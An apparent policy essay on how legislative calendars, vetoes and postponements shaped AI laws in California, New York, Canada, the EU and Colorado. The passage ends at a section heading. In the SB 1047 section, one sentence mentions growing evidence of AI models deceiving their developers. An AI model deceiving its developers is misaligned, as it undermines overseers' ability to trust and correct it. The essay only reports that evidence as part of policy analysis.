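Members may leave uncontroversial votes until last, so an end-of-session rush does not mean that good bills fail. The harm comes when time runs out on a bill that has a majority. In Missouri, the House voted almost unanimously to raise teachers' pay, but the bill failed in the Senate because members were filibustering unrelated bills on landfills and sports betting. In Massachusetts, negotiators from the two chambers began the last day of the 2024 formal session with a dozen major bills still in talks and finished three, according to WBUR's *Inside the unproductive and contentious end* (2024). Leaders kept some of the other talks going, and several of those bills became law later that year.

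Legislatures try to spread out their work by setting deadlines before the end of the session. According to Erickson's *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting* (2018), about 75% of US state chambers had a deadline for introducing bills, about half had one for committee action, and a third had one for the committees that reconcile the two chambers' texts. Erickson, who advised legislatures on procedure for the National Conference of State Legislatures, recommends such deadlines because they allow bargaining to happen earlier. But a bill can also fail through inaction at each deadline, and Governing reports that many do. The political scientist Alex Garlick told Governing that last-minute lawmaking empowers "whoever is delaying."

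Short sessions don't clearly stop more bills overall. LexisNexis, which sells legislative tracking, reports that passage rates are generally higher in states with shorter sessions, such as Utah, which has a 45-day session. One reason may be that legislators with little time scrutinize bills less. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023), a study of about 180,000 bills in 44 states, found that the second chamber was more likely to accept the first chamber's bills unchanged where legislators had less time and fewer resources. A lack of time can therefore help bills that nobody is fighting, but it can hurt bills with determined opponents, which include most AI safety bills.

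Control of the schedule also has different effects at different stages. Howard and Provins (2026), in *When Process Becomes Power*, compared the rules of state chambers and found that they give the majority and the minority different openings at different points, rather than helping one party uniformly.

After a bill passes, inaction often helps its supporters, because in most states a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time. Erickson lists 11 states where the governor can instead kill some bills by doing nothing, which is called a pocket veto. This usually works only after the legislature has adjourned, when members can no longer respond. The list includes New York but not California, two states whose governors have each dealt with a major AI safety bill.

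### California's lost year

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, developers of the most powerful models would have had to write safety plans and risk assessments, pay for annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state board would have overseen them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

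Legislators were still amending the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The two chambers gave their final approval on 28 and 29 August, a few days before the deadline for passing bills. The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September. According to Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, it was one of 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him as the session closed, all of which he had to decide by 30 September. He vetoed it on the 29th.

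In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto defeated SB 1047, not the calendar. The bill would have become law if he had done nothing, so he had to stop it openly and give reasons. Legislators formally had 60 days, not counting recesses, to consider an override, and their session ended for good on 30 November, according to the California State Assembly (2024). But an override needs 54 votes in the Assembly, and fewer than 50 members had voted for the bill, so more time would not have supplied the missing votes.

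When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the legislature's two-year session was nearly over, so Wiener could not answer his objections with a revised bill that autumn. He had to start again with a new legislature in January 2025. If the bill had reached Newsom in June 2024, the two would have had the rest of the summer to negotiate a text that Newsom would sign.

Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large developers must publish their safety frameworks, they and members of the public can report dangerous incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and whistleblowers get legal protection. A state department must also recommend updates every year. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts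 Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls the law a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. It drops the audits, the oversight board and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

SB 53 still selects models by computing power, the method Newsom had criticised. It adds a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall only on big companies, but none of its tests depend on how the model is used. This is weak evidence that the veto message didn't give his real reason for delay, because its objection still applied when he signed SB 53. The weight of the duties had changed much more than the threshold, and he could reply that a light duty to publish does less damage if the threshold is wrong.

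Most of SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, and most of SB 1047's would have begun a year earlier. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year. Bommasani and colleagues list changes from the nine months after the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. There was also more evidence of models deceiving their developers.

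Most of that evidence comes from reports that companies chose to publish, so the public still had some of the information that a law would have required. During that year, nobody could penalise a developer under this kind of law for breaking its own safety plan, and no outside auditor had a legal right to check such a plan. The loss of audits may matter more, since SB 53 doesn't require them.

The extra year also had benefits. Bommasani and colleagues gave legislators a shared body of evidence, and SB 53 became a model for other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Illinois legislators built on the California and New York laws and added an independent audit, with nearly unanimous support. The audit idea thus returned almost two years after the veto, in a bill that was on the governor's desk by June 2026.

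### New York's six months

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, passed both chambers in June 2025. The New York legislature delivers passed bills to the governor in batches over the rest of the year, usually on a schedule that its leaders agree with the governor's office. The time limit for signing starts only on delivery, so most of the wait falls outside the official period, as with the White House reviews.

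Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes with its sponsors. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it when they return in January. The legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Same as SB 53 |
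| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
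| Start of most duties | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The bill's duties would have begun in September 2025 if Hochul had signed it as soon as it passed, and in March 2026 if she had signed the same text in December. The amendments moved the start more than nine months past March 2026, so they caused more of the delay than the wait for her signature did.

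Hochul had the stronger position in the talks. The bill would lapse if she left it unsigned after the legislature's final adjournment. Democrats had also just lost the two-thirds Senate majority that makes a threat to override credible, which City & State (2026) describes as a loss of negotiating leverage. Opponents also used the time to begin a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress, through a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

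It is hard to say how much of the change came from the calendar. Hochul could have demanded the same concessions in June, because her power to veto didn't depend on the wait. But California enacted SB 53 during the wait, which gave her a weaker text that a large state had already adopted, and she pressed for New York to match it. Some of the changes strengthened the act, such as a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The amended version also kept the 72-hour limit for incident reports. The new office needs time to hire people, which is a legitimate reason for part of the later start.

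### Canada and Britain

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as the last part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems, but left the definition of that term to later regulations. The government expected the duties to start in 2025 at the earliest.

The House of Commons took until April 2023 to send the bill to a committee, which began hearings that September. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing AIDA, and in late 2023 the minister proposed extensive amendments. In 2024 the committee worked through the text in order, and it was still on the privacy sections when a dispute over government documents tied up the House that autumn. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session, and unfinished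 government bills lapsed.

After prorogation, the Canadian House can vote to bring a government bill back in the next session at the stage it had reached. But Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election in March before the new session began, and an election ends every pending bill for good.

The calendar ended AIDA, but weak support explains why the bill was still unfinished in 2025 and why nobody revived it. The government had 30 months and didn't get it through one chamber. After winning the election, the government didn't reintroduce the bill, and the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that it wouldn't return in its old form. In Missouri, by contrast, legislators passed a law raising teachers' minimum pay the year after the teachers' bill ran out of time, which suggests that time really had been the obstacle.

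The British government's AI bill stalled before it reached Parliament, so the legislative calendar didn't block it. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. Ministers then put it off, reportedly to stay in step with the United States and to deal with a dispute over copyright, and hadn't introduced one by December 2026. The British government has more control over its parliament's time than almost any other in Döring's comparison, so it can't easily blame a crowded schedule. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, got his own AI regulation bill through the Lords in May 2024, but it lapsed within weeks because of the general election. It would probably have failed in the Commons anyway, because the government of the day hadn't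 supported it.

### Carrying bills over

The simplest remedy for a session deadline is to let a bill resume in the next session where it stopped. Many US states do this between the two years of a legislative term. MultiState's *2025 Legislative Session Dates* shows that Alaska carried bills over from 2025 to 2026 but Alabama did not.

Since Döring's study, Britain has begun to let the Commons carry government bills over from one session to the next. Ministers used this for the Online Safety Bill, introduced in March 2022 and enacted in October 2023. They also carried over a data protection bill in 2023, but it lapsed at the 2024 election, and the new government passed a law with much of the same content in 2025. Carry-over therefore protects a bill from the end of a session but not from an election, after which the bill needs a government that still wants it.

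Carry-over also removes some of the pressure to decide. Döring cites a Dutch bill that spent 15 years before parliament. Opponents who can't kill an AI bill through delay may still be content to keep it pending. Carry-over wouldn't have helped SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, which had already passed, but it might have helped AIDA if the election had come later.

### Guaranteed votes

A guaranteed vote prevents a committee chair from letting a bill lapse by never scheduling it. In 1988 Colorado's voters approved an amendment called GAVEL, short for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator", which requires committees to vote on every bill they receive. Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins studied its effects and concluded that control of the agenda had given the majority party more power over outcomes than its number of votes would explain. That supports the idea that some unscheduled bills would have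 passed.

Leaders in Colorado can still send a bill to a committee they expect to reject it. The amendment's main effect on such a bill is that somebody has to vote against it on the record. This could matter for AI safety, because a legislator who quietly lets a popular bill lapse may not want to vote against it in public. But guaranteed votes also take up limited legislative time. An average US state legislature receives 2,192 bills a year, according to Erickson, so guaranteeing a vote on all of them makes the shortage of time worse. Guaranteeing a vote on only a few requires someone to choose which.

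### Fast-track procedures

Fast-track rules set a deadline for a chamber to vote on a particular kind of measure, and usually limit debate and forbid amendments. Cox mentions urgency procedures that presidents can use in Brazil and Chile. In Brazil, a chamber that hasn't voted on an urgent bill within 45 days must stop most of its other legislative work until it does, so members who delay the urgent bill also delay their own bills.

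The best-known US example of a fast-track rule covers trade agreements. Under a procedure that began in 1974, Congress promises the president a vote on an agreement within 90 days of session, with no amendments. In December 2019 legislators introduced the bill to approve a new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and it became law 47 days later. But that bill had broad support after long negotiations, so the procedure explains only part of its speed. A majority can also switch off a fast-track rule that its chamber made for itself. When President George W. Bush sent Congress an agreement with Colombia in April 2008 against the wishes of House leaders, the House voted to remove the deadline, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011.

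Congress can also use fast-track procedures to repeal safety rules quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a simple majority in the Senate can force a vote to cancel a recent agency rule. Congress used this power once in the act's first 20 years and then 16 times in 2017 and 2018, when one party held the presidency and both chambers. A fast track for AI legislation would help whichever side held the majority, including one that wanted to repeal an AI law.

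Congress went furthest with military bases, which members had resisted closing because each closure eliminated jobs in some member's district. From 1988 it let an independent commission draw up a single list, and under a later version of the procedure the closures went ahead unless both chambers voted to reject the whole list within 45 days. Members who wanted to save a base had to assemble a majority, and Congress didn't block any of the five lists. The procedure worked partly because most members supported closing bases in general, though not in their own districts. A similar procedure for AI rules would first need a legislative majority that wanted the rules and was willing to give up its own chance to stall them.

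## Moving the start date of a law already passed

Opponents can still delay a law after it passes, but they need a second law to move its application date. In the EU, the European Commission must propose that second law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must both approve it. In 2026 all three agreed to postpone the largest part of the AI Act, and the postponement took effect six days before the first postponed duties were due to begin.

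That part covers what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or helps the police. Others are safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, check the data it was trained on, document how it works and design it so people can oversee it.

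| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Most other transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
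| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

### From "no grace period" to a postponement

In 2025 the Polish government drafted ideas for simplifying EU digital law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), these included "stop the clock" legislation, which postpones duties already enacted. The EU had just done this for rules on companies' sustainability reporting.

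On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative published their open letter, whose signatories came from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The executives wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers of general-purpose models faced their first duties a month later. Alphabet and Meta also pressed for a years-long delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

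The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). On 22 September, a Commission official told members of the Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that a draft of the Commission's plans to simplify digital law still left the AI dates unchanged. Nine days later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

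Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, reported the change under a headline that placed it "after Big Tech pushback". The pushback did come first, but that doesn't establish that it caused the change. Since July, the bodies writing the Act's technical standards had also missed a second deadline, in August. The companies also got less than they had asked for, since the duties on general-purpose models had begun on time and the proposal didn't change their start date.

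The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Talks between them broke down in late April, and they reached a deal on 7 May. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it. The AI Act had taken almost 1,200 days, so postponing its duties took about a fifth as long as enacting them.

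### What the approaching date did to the negotiations

Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, criticised the Commission for combining the postponement with other amendments. She had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament and thought a separate law changing only the dates could have passed in as little as a couple of months. If the combined text was not ready by 2 August 2026, the original duties would begin and then stop again a few months later. Almost nobody wanted that, so the date put pressure on the Parliament and the Council to accept amendments they might otherwise have debated for longer.

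The pressure helped more than one side. Spain proposed a new ban on some AI systems. In a Council of the European Union working paper, Belgium supported the aim but objected to any delay to the rest of the text. The final law nevertheless banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they considered exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final law kept a simpler version of that requirement.

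Other amendments loosened the Act's requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must still take measures to support this. The definition of "safety component" now excludes software that only assists users or improves efficiency.

The change in default is clearest for machinery. Under the old text, the Act's duties would have applied automatically to high-risk AI in machinery. Now the Commission must write equivalent duties into the separate EU law on machinery, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does nothing, machinery makers will have no such duties on that date.

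This partly supports the argument that opponents can use extra time to weaken a rule. But here the same law both delayed and weakened the Act, and it also made parts of the Act stricter.

### The missing standards

Legislators explained in the new law's preamble that technical standards and official guidance were late, and that many national governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

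Standards matter because the Act's duties are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, and a standard can turn that into a procedure engineers can follow. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching duty. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still unfinished.

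Caroli points out that companies don't legally need standards, because they can show compliance in other ways. She considers the missing national authorities more serious, since nobody can enforce the rules without them. The Act required governments to name these authorities by August 2025. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Governments that had been slow to appoint authorities voted in the Council to postpone the duties, partly because there weren't enough authorities. The Commission gave missing guidance as a reason for its proposal, though writing that guidance was its own job. They may not have wanted the delay, but an institution that can postpone a law by failing to prepare for it has less reason to prepare on time.

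Duties can start without harmonised standards, as they did for general-purpose models. The Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, and their developers rely on a voluntary code of practice. But few companies develop such models. The high-risk rules cover thousands of businesses in fields as different as education and medical devices, and many have no staff who specialise in AI regulation. For them the lack of standards was a good reason for some delay, though not necessarily for 16 months.

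### Was it strategic delay?

The stated reason for the postponement includes a condition that would end it, and people are working to meet that condition. The case for delay in the companies' letter of July 2025 is weaker. The companies cited the missing standards and guidance, but they also asked for time to allow "further simplification of the new rules". Nobody can say when rules are simple enough, and a company that wanted different rules would still have wanted the pause if every standard had been ready. The signatories were open about this aim, but that part of their request still fits the definition of strategic delay.

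The letter complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models hadn't come out. The Commission published it a week later, and Mistral, which had signed the letter, then signed the code. This is some evidence that the missing code had been Mistral's real difficulty, although signing also had other advantages, and it is little evidence about the letter's other signatories.

Smaller companies made a narrower request in *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter on the website of DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms. The letter argued that most standards would arrive after the duties began and asked the Commission to "get the AI Act timeline right", which the postponement roughly does.

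It is still unknown whether there will be another request for delay. Under the preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time" to avoid further delays, but there is no consequence if it doesn't. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, companies can make the same argument again, though it would be weaker because they and the authorities would have had more than a year's warning.

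Banks, which use AI to decide who gets a loan, welcomed the extra time to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Companies that had already paid to comply by August 2026 lost their head start. In the meantime, people who apply for loans or jobs lose the protection of the new duties, though data protection and anti-discrimination law still covers them.

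The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) plays down that last loss. It calls the amendments "technical in nature" and gives this as a reason for not carrying out an impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies a major proposal. It also says they shouldn't change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they leave the scope of the rules and the main requirements alone. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, similarly predicted that the new dates would pass because they concerned only "sequencing and timing".

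This reasoning treats a duty that starts in December 2027 as equivalent to the same duty starting in August 2026, but only the earlier date would cover a person whom a faulty hiring system rejects in early 2027. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum has no matching estimate of the harm that the postponed duties would have prevented. Without one, nobody can calculate whether the delay is worthwhile. Caroli accepts that there was no time for a proper impact assessment, but notes that companies usually demand one for every proposal and didn't complain this time.

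### Did the extra time fix anything?

Critics of the postponement disagree about the Act itself. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported regret among experts and members of the Parliament that the EU was retreating from rules it had adopted a year before. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the postponement mostly provided more time and left the real faults in the Act's design unfixed.

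Her main example is the standards. They have to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may be almost useless in another. More time doesn't solve this unless somebody changes the plan. There are also too few testing bodies qualified to assess a product under both the AI Act and the other EU laws that apply to it. The EU gave national governments another year to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under official supervision. But it didn't settle who supervises a sandbox when several laws apply.

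Raposo's criticism is a little too sweeping. The new law lets testing bodies apply once to qualify under several laws, and it temporarily allows some existing bodies to assess high-risk AI, which should ease the shortage. The first harmonised standard also appeared a month after her article. But companies that were waiting for standards in August 2026 still don't have most of them. She adds that long uncertainty favours companies with the lawyers and money to cope with it. If so, a delay may benefit large firms more than the small ones politicians often say it will help.

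The campaign group The Good Lobby similarly concludes that "a delay is not a solution", and notes that some of the infrastructure behind the Act is still unfinished.

### A floating date or a fixed one

The Commission first proposed a start date that depended on its own judgment. The duties on stand-alone systems would begin six months after it formally decided that adequate support, such as standards or guidelines, was available. For systems built into products the gap was 12 months. If the Commission made no such decision, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For a decision on date $d$, the duties on stand-alone systems would therefore start on

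$$\min(d + 6 \text{ months},\ \text{2 December 2027})$$

The Parliament and the Council removed the decision and kept the two final dates.

Caroli saw that companies could exploit the floating version by slowing down the standards on which the duties depend. If the standards are ready in time for a Commission decision on 1 February 2027, the duties begin on 1 August. If the committee writing them takes four more months, the duties begin on 1 December, and nobody has had to persuade a legislator or win a vote. Companies supply many of the experts on such committees, and an expert can cause months of delay just by asking for another round of comments, which may also be a reasonable request.

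The Commission could have limited this. As Kennedys explains, the start depended on the Commission's decision and not on whether standards existed, so it could have decided that guidelines were enough. The Act also lets it write common specifications if standards don't arrive. But companies would have had a strong reason to lobby the Commission about its decision. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), a report in the legal trade press, objected that the uncertain timing could make matters more complex. A company might have had only six months' notice of its start date, which is a short time to document and test a complicated system.

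If the start date is fixed, late standards do not postpone it by themselves. Anyone who wants more time needs a new Commission proposal and the approval of both the Parliament and the Council, which makes a fixed date much harder to exploit.

However, legislators obtained this security by fixing the start date at the latest one the floating version allowed. Under the floating version, the duties might have begun sooner. Every company now gets the full delay it could have gained by slowing the standards, whether or not it tried to.

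The difference between the fixed and floating versions is probably a few months. For the duties on stand-alone systems to start before the fixed date, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027. Only one harmonised standard was ready by October 2026, so a decision early in 2027 would have had to rest largely on guidelines. A decision on 1 January 2027 would have started the duties five months earlier than they will now start. If the fixed date holds, it is a reasonable trade for those months, because companies, testing bodies and authorities can all plan for it. If legislators move it again, the floating version will look better in hindsight, although they could have moved its final dates too.

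### Products already on the market

The new dates also determine which products are exempt from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111 of the Act, the duties don't cover a system that was on the market before the application date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption for existing products, known as grandfathering, was in the original Act, but the postponement extended it to everything that companies launch during the extra months.

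Suppose a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants on 1 November 2027. Under the original dates, the company would have had to meet all the duties before its first sale. Now the program is exempt, and so are the copies sold in 2028 and 2029, because a single sale before the cut-off exempts the whole type and model. If the design stays essentially the same until late 2030, employers will have used the program for three years without the high-risk duties applying to it, even though the postponement was only 16 months. A competitor that launches an almost identical program in January 2028 must comply from the start.

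Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the cut-off, and afterwards to avoid large changes, including changes that would make the system safer.

For high-risk systems built into products, the postponement delayed the application date by one year but moved the cut-off by two. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, including those whose duties would begin only in 2027. The cut-off is now the same as the application date, which for these systems is 2 August 2028.

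The damage is limited partly because AI products change quickly. A hiring program from 2027 may be hard to sell in 2030 unless its maker replaces the underlying model, which would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption. The exemption is likely to last longest for equipment that companies rarely redesign, such as some medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and legislators didn't move that date. There is a fair argument for grandfathering, since without it a hospital might have to stop using equipment it bought legally.

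The EU used a less generous rule for marking AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months to comply, down from the six the Commission had proposed, so a company gained at most four months by launching early. Grandfathering with an end date weakens protection much less than an exemption that lasts until a system is redesigned.

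### What started on time

The postponement did not affect a large part of the AI Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that it didn't suspend the bans on certain AI practices or the duties on general-purpose models, both of which already applied. Most of the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, so companies must now tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law also expands the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

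The rules for those models are the most relevant to the dangers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The chief executives' letter also asked for a pause on these rules, but they didn't get one.

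The EU postponed its rules on how organisations use AI for sensitive decisions by 16 months and its rules on AI in products by 12 months, but its rules on the most powerful models started on schedule. Saying that the EU delayed its AI safety law is therefore misleading. The postponement had little direct effect on protection against an AI catastrophe, but it considerably set back protection against harms such as unfair hiring software.

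This also affects how strongly growth in AI capability counts against the delay. A duty to document and oversee a hiring program, like a ban on fraud, doesn't go out of date when models can do longer tasks. Rapid progress matters more where the two groups of rules overlap. Suppose a company builds an AI agent on one of the most capable models and sells it to help run an electricity grid. The model's developer already has duties to reduce severe risks, but the company selling the agent has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027. If it starts selling the agent before then, it may have none until it significantly changes the design.

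## The interval between passage and effect

A postponed law still takes effect on its new date if nobody acts, but postponement lengthens the period in which legislators can most easily replace it.

Part of the reason is that preparing for a law is a one-time cost. Suppose a company must spend $2 million to prepare and then $200,000 a year to keep complying. Before it has spent anything, repeal would save it $2.2 million in the first year. Once it has prepared, repeal would save it only $200,000 a year and would also help rivals that never prepared. The company then has much less reason to lobby against the law and may even defend it. Large companies usually start preparing before the application date, so this shift can begin early.

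A law that doesn't yet bind anyone has no beneficiaries. No rejected job applicant, for example, has used it to get a decision reversed, so none will come to a hearing to defend it. There is also no evidence of what the law costs, so its critics can keep predicting the worst.

A longer interval is also more likely to contain an election. The US holds general elections every 24 months, so an interval of $L$ months that starts at a random time contains one with probability $L/24$ if $L$ is at most 24. A 12-month interval has a 50% chance of containing an election, and an interval of 24 months or more always contains one.

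### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad US state law on AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024, and both chambers approved it by 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May but published his reservations and urged legislators to revise it before its requirements were due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

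A bill to revise Colorado's 2024 AI law failed in spring 2025. That August, Governor Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and Senator Rodriguez introduced SB 25B-004. The first version would have replaced the 2024 provisions with new rules, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. Negotiators couldn't agree on the new rules, and the version Polis signed on 28 August only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026 (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). A separate House bill would have delayed the start to August 2027 and limited the law to decisions about employment or public safety.

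Legislators may have chosen 30 June partly because the bill's title had described measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026" from the start. Colorado's constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject, which limits how far members can amend the bill. The date fell about seven weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session, so legislators had one more full session to rewrite the law.

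The replacement bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May 2026, passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and became law on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. Rodriguez, the original law's main sponsor, also sponsored the replacement, so opponents didn't simply overturn the law against its supporters' wishes. But he was negotiating under a deadline, while the law faced a federal lawsuit and a governor who had wanted changes since 2024.

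### What the replacement dropped

The table compares two laws from the Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189*. Both divide duties between developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use them to make decisions about people.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision | Technology that uses personal data and "materially influences" a decision |
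| Areas of life | Education, jobs, lending, public services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| What developers give deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and how they tested for and reduced bias | Uses, limits, categories of training data, and instructions for use and human review |
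| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Required of deployers | None |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Required of developers and deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | To each consumer, with the system's purpose and a contact | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
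| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | The main reasons, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more on request |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Small businesses | Deployers with fewer than 50 staff could avoid several duties | No general exemption by size |
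| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations | Attorney general only, normally after 60 days to fix the violation |

A few smaller changes don't fit this pattern of loosening. The 2024 law required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and Colorado moved a version of that duty into a separate 2026 law on chatbots. The replacement also cancels contract clauses that protect a company from paying for its own discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises businesses to review their contracts with AI suppliers at once. The law firm also lists special arrangements for health care, insurers, lenders and schools.

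Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state shifted its attention from the technology to its outcomes. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) calls the new framework "decidedly narrower". The table mostly supports Davis Polk. The main surviving protections help a person after an unfavourable decision, while nearly all the duties to look for discrimination beforehand are gone. A woman rejected by a hiring program can learn that the program played a part and ask for a human to review the decision. But she can't easily tell whether it rejects women more often than men, and SB 26-189 doesn't require the employer to find out.

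Colorado replaced the original duties before they had any practical force, so it did not learn whether they would have worked. Companies might, for example, have produced impact assessments that nobody read.

### A lawsuit and a pause

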